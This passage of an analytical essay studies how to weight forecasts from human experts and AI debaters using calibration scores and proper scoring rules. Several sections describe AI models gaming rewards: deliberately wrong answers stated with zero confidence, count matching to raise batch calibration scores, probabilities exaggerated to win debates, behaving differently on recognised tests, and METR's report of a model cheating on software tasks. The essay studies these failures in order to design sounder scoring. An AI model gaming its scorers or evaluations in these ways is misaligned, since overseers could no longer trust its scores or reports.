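With ten seed questions, each test set contains only two, too few to penalise overconfidence much. On two questions, a perfectly calibrated pool averages a calibration score of 0.56. A pool whose 90% ranges miss 40% of the true values still averages 0.33, so it would outscore the calibrated pool if its information score were more than about 1.7 times as high. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score. If every test set had two questions and the medians were unbiased, an average calibration score of 0.43 would mean that about a quarter of the true values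 fell outside ranges meant to miss 10%.

There is some evidence that the performance-weighted pools were also closer to the truth. Their medians were nearer the true value in 74% of Eggstaff and colleagues' 75 million test predictions, which overlap heavily. But Cooke mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference in how close the two pools' medians were to the true value.

To test whether experts really differ in skill, Cooke and colleagues took a different approach. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members, question by question, a thousand times. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores in 20 of the 49 studies, while luck would produce two or three such studies. So some experts are consistently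 better than others, at least within a set of seed questions. However, shuffling would also break up a count matcher's answers, so the test can't distinguish consistent skill from consistent gaming.

Finding the better experts is still difficult with few questions. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true values. The second expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten. Performance weighting also helps most when the panel includes an excellent expert. In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was typically 2.1 times that of the equal-weight pool if the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and 1.2 times otherwise.

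### From seed questions to real targets

All these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a rare case in which the answers to the target questions became known. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 seed questions by predicting office rent indices for large Dutch cities. For the target questions, they predicted the rents of properties that an investment firm managed, and the firm looked up the actual rents a year later.

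In his split-half analysis, Cooke appears to have divided this study's questions at the same point, since the scores for his first half match those for the 16 indices. When the experts were weighted by their performance on the indices, the pool's calibration score on the property rents was 0.35, compared with 0.18 under equal weights, and its information score was four times as high. Skill carried over to the targets here, but the experts could expect somebody to look up the rents eventually, so the study is weak evidence about questions that nobody can check.

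The seed questions must also resemble the targets. In a study of space debris, the seed questions asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real figures varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call this an unsuccessful choice of seed questions. A study of dikes used seed questions that were closer to its targets. They asked how far water levels would differ from a model's predictions at about 2 metres above the baseline, while the targets concerned levels above 3.5 metres.

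None of this evidence shows that weighting is safe against a strategic expert. The tests measured whether skill persists between questions that were all going to be scored, and they used experts whom nobody had identified as strategic. Ann would pass these tests because she answers every seed question honestly.

### Test questions that an AI already knows or recognises

An AI debater may also have read the answers to the seed questions, because its training data can include the table that the analyst used to write the questions, or a later article that repeats it. Suppose one debater has memorised the answers to half the yes-or-no seed questions and says 50% on the rest because it knows nothing about them. Its average Brier score is 0.125. A second debater has memorised none of the answers but forecasts well, and averages 0.16. The first debater gets more weight, but on new questions it will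 score 0.25 and the second will still score about 0.16. A proper scoring rule doesn't correct this, because both debaters are reporting honestly.

Past forecasting questions seem to avoid the problem if the events happened after the model's training data ended, but answers can leak in other ways:

- The developer may have updated the model with later documents, so the stated end date is not the real one.
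- A search tool limited to old pages can return a page that its publisher has since edited.
- Someone who writes questions from later news reports may mostly ask about things that happened, so a model can score well by guessing yes.

An auditor can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data. A sharp drop suggests memorisation, although the later questions may also be harder. Similar scores are reassuring only if the search tool and the wording of the questions haven't leaked the later answers.

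A debater might also behave differently on questions it recognises as tests. Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that some language models can tell when someone is evaluating them. Recognition can be easy, since a question about 2050 clearly won't be scored this year. The debater could plan to exploit this, or it could simply be more careful with questions that look like exam questions. Either way, its seed score would overstate how well it answers the target questions.

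### Choosing questions that are harder to exploit

The best protection against memorised answers is a question whose answer doesn't exist yet, but the analyst then can't set the weights until the answers arrive. Such questions also have to resolve soon, which makes them unlike targets about the distant future. Unpublished data, such as new measurements or a company's internal records, avoid the delay but may leak, and an expert may know someone who has seen them. If the analyst sends the questions to an AI system that another company runs, she should not reuse them, since she can't be sure they will stay out of later training data. Writing new seed questions also adds work to studies that, according to Cooke and Goossens, mostly took one to three months of a person's time.

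To stop experts from treating targets differently from seed questions, the analyst can mix the two and make them hard to tell apart. Both sets should cover the same topics, periods and units, in the same style. She can test this by asking people or models who haven't seen the answers to sort the questions into seeds and targets. If they do much better than chance, an expert could too. An expert who knows which measurements exist in her field might still be able to sort the questions even when the testers can't.

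The analyst can also resolve some of the targets later. After collecting all the answers, the analyst picks some targets at random and pays for the research needed to settle them. If each target has a one in ten chance of being picked, multiplying the scores of those picked by ten gives every expert the same expected total as scoring them all. A proper rule therefore stays proper, although luck affects the scores more. The draw has to come after the answers and include the difficult targets, because if the analyst settles only the cheap ones, experts can slant their answers on the rest.

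Random checks also don't reduce what an expert can gain by lying. Even if the council could settle the speed-limit question, Ann's lie would worsen her expected Brier score by only about 0.04. To outweigh a €20,000 contract, the council would have to offer her more than half a million euros for a perfect score, so barring her firm from the contract is cheaper. Scores from late checks also can't change the weights in the current decision, so they deter only experts who are still waiting for payment or care about future work.

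Some targets have parts that resolve sooner. The council can't observe the deaths it prevented, but it can measure how much average speeds fall on a few trial streets and score the experts on that. The step from lower speeds to fewer deaths remains unscored, so an expert can still mislead the council about how many deaths a given fall in speed prevents.

### Scoring experts against each other

If none of the questions resolve, the analyst can still compare experts' answers. The obvious rule rewards an expert for giving an answer close to her colleague's, which encourages her to guess what the colleague will say. If Ann believes the probability is 80% but expects Bea to say 50%, she does best to say 50%.

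A better rule uses Ann's answer to predict Bea's. Suppose each expert privately judges the evidence for a claim to be strong or weak, and the analyst knows that Bea agrees with Ann 70% of the time, whichever judgement Ann reaches. When Ann says "strong", the analyst predicts a 70% chance that Bea will say "strong", and gives Ann the Brier score of that prediction. If Bea is honest, Ann expects a penalty of 0.21 when she tells the truth and 0.37 when she lies.

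But if both of them always say "strong" without looking at the evidence, each gets a penalty of only 0.09. Two copies of one model could easily settle on an uninformative answer like this. The rule also discourages an expert from reporting something important that her colleague missed. If Ann has found a flaw in the evidence but is 90% sure that Bea will call it strong, her expected penalty is 0.13 if she agrees with Bea and 0.45 if she tells the truth. Like the other scores, this one also doesn't remove the incentive Ann's contract gives her. Peer scores are therefore a poor basis for weights when experts can coordinate or have a stake, though a large disagreement between experts is still useful to the judge.

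### Comparing answers on seeds and targets

An analyst who can't score the targets can still check whether an expert answers them in the same way as the seed questions. The analyst can start with the width of the expert's ranges, which doesn't depend on the true values. For each question, the analyst divides the expert's 90% range by the typical width of the other experts' ranges, to allow for targets being harder than seed questions. The analyst then takes the logarithm of each ratio and compares the average for the targets with the average for the seed questions.

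Suppose an expert's ranges are as wide as her colleagues' on ten seed questions and half as wide on twenty targets. The average logarithm of her relative width then differs by 0.69 between the two sets. If the logarithms typically vary by about 0.4 from question to question, and the questions are independent, the standard error is about 0.15, so the change is far too large to attribute to chance. A narrowing of 15% would be about one standard error and would go unnoticed. With 200 seed questions and 200 targets, which an AI debater could answer easily, the analyst could detect a narrowing of about 8%.

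The real-estate study gave an unremarkable result. The portfolio manager who received all the weight had an information score of 0.86 on the seed questions and 0.79 on all questions together, while the least informative expert had 0.16 and 0.25. The five experts ranked in the same order on both scores, and Cooke and Goossens describe the two patterns as comparable. The scores for all questions include the seed questions, though, so comparing seeds directly with targets would be a sharper test.

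A change in width can be innocent, because an expert may know more about the targets, which are often closer to her own work than the seed questions are. An auditor should ask for her reasons before reducing her weight.

Checking widths also can't detect an expert who shifts all her quantiles by the same amount, so the auditor should check how often her median lies above her colleagues' typical median. Suppose this happens on half the seed questions, but on nine out of ten targets where a high answer would benefit her. If she were equally likely to be above or below on each target, independently of the others, she would be above on nine or more only about 1% of the time. She may still be right, since people with an interest in a subject often know a lot about it. An expert who cares about only one target can escape both checks, because they rely on patterns across several targets. For a decision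 that rests on one question, the analyst should ask about stakes before choosing the panel and recompute the pool without anyone who has a large stake.

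## Training AI debaters against a score

An AI debater trained on a score may learn to game it without anyone working out how, whereas a human expert has to work that out first. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over many questions, this becomes a search for answers that score well, whether or not they are honest.

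Training can search very thoroughly for ways to raise the score. An expert on a human panel typically answers ten seed questions, once each. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer 20,000 questions 32 times each, which gave the algorithm 640,000 scored answers to learn from. People may also ignore a small gain from misreporting, but training will reinforce the misreporting unless random variation in the scores hides the gain. Figures below without a cited source follow from the definitions.

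### Rewarding each forecast

The simplest reward that encourages honest forecasts is the negative Brier score of each forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on live questions about upcoming events, uses this reward and gives −1, the lowest possible score, to an answer without a valid probability.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the same reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model. They started with 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and later added 100,000 generated by a program. On 1,265 newer questions, the model's combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062. OpenAI's o1, which was probably far larger, scored 0.202 and 0.093, and the market's prices scored 0.151 and 0.043. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting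 and Prediction* (2026) says the result suggests, but does not establish, that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

The same reward produced overconfident forecasts under a standard training algorithm called GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples several answers, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. With GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, only 7.9% were that extreme.

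Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model gives two answers, 70% and 100%. Dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 to whichever answer came closer and −1 to the other. The 100% answer comes closer 70% of the time, so it averages +0.4, and training pushes the model towards certainty. Without the division, the 100% answer gets +0.045 if the event happens and −0.255 if it doesn't. It averages −0.045, so training favours the honest answer.

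The division has turned a proper score into a contest with one winner, like the one Alice could not win by being honest. An auditor should therefore check both the reward formula and what the training algorithm does with the reward.

Extra rewards can also weaken the incentive to be honest. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, proves that honesty stays optimal if the developer adds a penalty for badly formatted answers, because the penalty is zero for every valid answer. Turtel and colleagues penalised gibberish and missing explanations, but their scoring program could also add a bonus for a good explanation. This bonus rewards exaggeration if the program gives higher scores to explanations that sound confident. *AlphaBet* also notes that the logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper once the developer sets a minimum probability to avoid infinite penalties. The capped score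 in the FluSight challenge had the same defect.

Repeating questions is another risk. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once because it learned the outcomes on a second pass. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and recommends measures such as stopping early.

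### When the model chooses what it is scored on

A proper score rewards honesty about a given event but doesn't stop a model from choosing an easier event to predict. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the model gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. If it accurately reports a probability p of being right, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero if the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. The safest choice on a hard question is therefore to give an answer that is certainly wrong and report 0% confidence.

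Damani and colleagues took a model that answered about 63% of questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero but its calibration was perfect, because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

Their remedy is to add one point for a right answer. The expected reward for an honest model is then p − p(1 − p), or p², which always rises with p. The size of the bonus matters, as the table shows:

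| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Bonus and Brier | Bonus and doubled Brier | Bonus and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model does better to answer wrongly on purpose when its chance of being right is below 50% under the doubled Brier score, or below about 65% under the logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues prove that, to prevent this, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the biggest gap between the penalties for right and wrong answers at the same stated confidence. This gap is never more than 1 for the Brier score, but it has no limit for the logarithmic score, so no fixed bonus is large enough there.

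Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested these rewards on a model with 3 billion parameters. The questions required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. Its accuracy after training was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
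| Bonus and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Bonus and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Bonus and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model gave up mostly on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The theory shows which rewards a model could exploit, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the model will learn to exploit them in training. The doubled Brier score hardly changed the model's accuracy on one set of maths problems, but reduced it to almost nothing on a second set. Damani and colleagues found that the effect of the logarithmic score also depended on the task. A model that had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution stopped guessing, while on ordinary questions the same reward lowered accuracy only from 63.0% to 59.5%. Even with a reward that Tan and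 colleagues prove safe, a model scored only 33% on easy problems in the second maths set, compared with 53% with a reward based on right answers alone.

A debater that picks its own factual claims has the same freedom, although neither experiment involved debaters. If the judge scores those claims with the Brier score, the debater can fill its record with claims it is sure about, such as that the city has a speed limit. A bonus for true claims doesn't help, since obvious truths earn it too. The judge or another neutral party should therefore choose the claims to be scored and put the same ones to both debaters.

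### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Training can greatly improve calibration when the reward is safe. A model trained with Damani and colleagues' combined reward had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question used in training, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Their accuracy was similar, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. Telling the second model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

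*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) agrees that rewarding only right answers makes models more overconfident, but it reports that existing ways of training accuracy and calibration together noticeably lower performance. The loss was only about one percentage point in Damani and colleagues' main experiment, so its size seems to depend on the model and the task.

Much of the improvement disappears on unfamiliar questions. Across six other datasets, Damani and colleagues' model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, still better than 0.46 for the model rewarded only for right answers and 0.40 for the model before training. But its confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. An auditor can test a debater for this by asking about a claim in one session and its opposite in another.

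A good result on one set of questions can also be a coincidence. The overconfident model gave confidences of 85% to 100% on every question and looked well calibrated on a dataset where about 90% of its answers happened to be right. Seed questions should therefore vary in difficulty.

A developer could also leave the debater unchanged and train a separate model to estimate how likely the debater's answers are to be right. In Damani and colleagues' tests, a separate model had an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones, almost as good as the results from training the answering model itself. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for comparing the two approaches with equal data and computing power. For debates, a separate model also has the advantage that it isn't rewarded for winning.

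### Rewarding a whole batch

All the forecasting rewards above score one answer at a time. Cooke's calibration score has to be calculated over a batch, so the value of one answer depends on the others. Suppose nine of ten true values have already landed in a debater's four intervals, and only the last one is open:

| Counts so far | Score if the last value falls below the 5% quantile | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above 95% |
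|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 1, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

A true value above the 95% quantile gives the best score in the first row and one of the worst in the second. If the developer uses this score as a reward, the debater can learn to miss deliberately when a miss would improve the batch's score. The weighted interval score would penalize such a miss in both rows.

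Count matching requires coordination between answers. A model could coordinate them in several situations:

- It sees all the questions together. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) arranges this on purpose, so that a model can set its confidence by comparing related questions.
- It remembers its earlier answers, as Lorenz and Fritz's expert personas did, since each kept its conversation history from task to task.
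- The prompt numbers the questions, so the model can learn to miss on question 1 and question 10, for example.
- The developer reuses one fixed set of questions, so the model can learn a separate habit for each.

The model could not coordinate its answers if it answered every question in a fresh session and the developer drew unnumbered questions at random from a large pool. It would then follow the same policy on every draw, so each true value would have the same set of probabilities of landing in the four intervals, independently of the others. However long it trained, its expected calibration score on ten questions would be at most about 0.45, as it is for an expert who shades all her answers alike.

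Fresh sessions do not protect the information score, however, because the randomised version of count matching needs no coordination and still makes the ranges look precise. A training algorithm could also find the strategy gradually, because the first step would already be rewarded. Suppose the model has no information about the answers and honestly states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on every question. If it replaces one answer in ten with a very narrow range that is sure to miss, its expected calibration score falls from 0.44 to 0.40, but its average information score rises from 0.23 to 0.61, so the product of the two more than doubles.

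Luck would slow this down because all ten answers share one noisy score, so the algorithm can't easily tell which answer helped. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that when a model learns from several rewards at once, those that vary most can dominate. A noisy batch score might therefore outweigh a steadier reward for accuracy.

Some existing methods calculate calibration rewards over a group, but the group consists of several answers to one question. Even these rewards can favor wrong answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a group in which one answer is right, the rest are wrong, and no two agree. The paper's calibration reward, used alone, ranks the right answer lowest. Adding one point for right answers ranks it highest, provided the calibration reward has a weight below 1.

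The ECE would be no safer as a batch reward, since it can also reward misreporting. A developer who wants to use the classical model's weights can still train the debater on a proper score for each answer and calculate the calibration score only afterwards, as a check. Training then doesn't reward the debater for matching counts, although the developer could reintroduce the problem by repeatedly choosing the version with the highest calibration score.

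### Models that exploit the scorer

A model can also raise its score by interfering with the scoring, and recent models sometimes do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task forbade. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

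The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not be a fixed trait of the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

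This is evidence that a capable model will sometimes break rules to get a good score. It doesn't show that a model will learn count matching, which breaks no rule and exploits the score exactly as Cooke defined it. Both possibilities matter when weighting AI debaters. The scoring program and the answers to the seed questions should be on a system the debaters can't reach, and an auditor should read a sample of the debaters' work, because the scores alone wouldn't show where METR's three estimates came from.

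### How sure debaters are of themselves

The most direct evidence on debaters' confidence is about their chances of winning. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last, although it should have been 50%, since the two sides' chances should add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more.

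The average confidence of models debating copies of themselves rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the models were told in the prompt that each side had exactly a 50% chance, their average started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but their answers varied far more.

If both debaters say they have an 83% chance of winning and one of them wins, their average Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50%. A judge who trusted these numbers would do worse than one who ignored them. But a debater can overrate its chances of winning and still give sensible probabilities for deaths or journey times, and nobody scored factual claims in these debates. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

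Whether a debater will win is a poor seed question, even though it resolves after every debate, because the debater influences the outcome. If it were rewarded only for accurate predictions, it could lose on purpose and forecast a loss, much as Damani and colleagues' model gave wrong answers with zero confidence.

### Giving one side the job of estimating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate in which debater A breaks a question into smaller claims and debater B estimates the probability that each claim is true. The protocol gives rewards in every round.

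The design responds to a weakness of earlier protocols. B had to choose a claim to dispute, but A could present an argument with a single false step that neither debater could feasibly find. One example is an argument about whether a very large number is prime.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and B knows that exactly one is false but not which one. If B has to pick one, it finds the error 1% of the time. If it can give each step a 99% probability, it reports everything it knows, including that the argument as a whole fails.

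The Brier score hardly separates a debater that has noticed the argument is broken from one that hasn't. B's honest answers have a total Brier score of 0.99, and the total would have been 1.00 if B had trusted A completely and given every step 100%. The total logarithmic penalty is 5.6 for the honest answers and infinite for complete trust, so it gives B a much stronger reason to report small doubts.

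The proof also relies on very accurate probabilities. In one case, where A splits a question into q claims, B's probability can be off by at most 1/q², which is one percentage point for ten claims and a hundredth of a percentage point for a hundred. The best forecasters in the training experiments had average calibration errors of 3 to 6 percentage points on familiar questions. The two measures aren't the same, but the gap between the numbers is large enough to suggest that current training would not meet this requirement for long arguments.

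### Rewarding accuracy and winning together

Rewarding a debater for both winning and stating accurate probabilities gives it a reason to report probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose a debater arguing for a lower speed limit believes the change has a 60% chance of reducing accidents on a trial street, which the city will later measure. If the debater states a probability r, its chance of winning the debate is 20% + r/2, because the judge is more impressed by a higher number. It gets one point for winning, plus k × (1 − its Brier score) for accuracy.

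| It says | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning | Expected reward if k = 1 | Expected reward if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.240 | 50% | 1.260 | 8.100 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 51.25% | 1.272 | 8.106 |
| 85% | 0.303 | 62.5% | 1.323 | 7.600 |
| 100% | 0.400 | 70% | 1.300 | 6.700 |

When winning and accuracy carry equal weight, the debater does best by saying 85%. Giving accuracy ten times the weight of winning reduces the exaggeration to 2.5 percentage points. The debater overstates its belief by s/(2k), where k is the weight on accuracy relative to winning and s is how fast its chance of winning rises with the stated probability, here 0.5.

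An opponent with the same belief and the opposite interest would say 35%. A judge who weighted the two equally would get 60%, which both debaters believe, because the exaggerations cancel. But if the first debater has earned 70% of the weight on earlier questions, the pooled probability is 70%. Unequal performance weights can therefore bias the answer even when both debaters know the same facts. The exaggerations also fail to cancel near 0% or 100%, where the limit of the scale keeps one debater from exaggerating as far as the other.

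The developer could deduct the benefit of winning, as Boutilier proposes, but would need to know how much each stated probability affects the judge. A simpler option is to hide the probabilities from the judge during training. The judge would choose the winner from the arguments alone, and a program would score the probabilities. The debater would then gain nothing in training by misstating them.

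Damani and colleagues used a similar separation, applying the Brier reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states the model's confidence. The model kept an accuracy of 62.0% and had an ECE of 0.08, instead of giving up on the questions. A developer could apply the accuracy reward only to a debater's stated probabilities and the reward for winning only to its arguments.

Neither separation is complete. A debater can write that an effect is "almost certain" in its argument and then state 60%, and a judge may remember the words rather than the number. The same model also produces both the argument and the probabilities, so if overstatement wins arguments, the model could learn to overstate its probabilities too. A developer worried about this can have the debaters argue and have a separate model, trained only for accuracy, read the debate and state the probabilities.

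### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained debaters on a calibration-based weight or tested whether a language model learns to match counts. The experiments show that models exploit some flawed rewards for confidence, and METR's evaluation shows that a recent model cheated on software tasks. These results and the mathematics of Cooke's score suggest that a debater would exploit it.

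In Zheng and Zhang's panel of three strong models, performance weights raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0% on the harder benchmark, but only from 93.9% to 94.0% on the easier one. In their panel of seven models, accuracy on the harder benchmark rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty. These results suggest that weighting is worth considering for models of uneven quality, but they can't show how well it would work once developers train models to earn the weights.

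A researcher could test this directly at fairly low cost by training copies of one model on quantile questions with known answers. Some copies would be rewarded with the product of calibration and information over batches of ten, and others with the weighted interval score of each answer. Half of each group would see the ten questions together, and the other half would answer each one in a fresh session. If the reasoning about batches is right, the average calibration score on new questions could rise well above 0.45 only for copies that were rewarded by batch and saw the questions together. Copies rewarded by batch in fresh sessions should stay below that limit while their ranges narrow and their weighted interval scores get worse. If neither of these batch-rewarded groups gave worse answers, count matching would seem less dangerous in practice than in theory, at least for models of that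 size.
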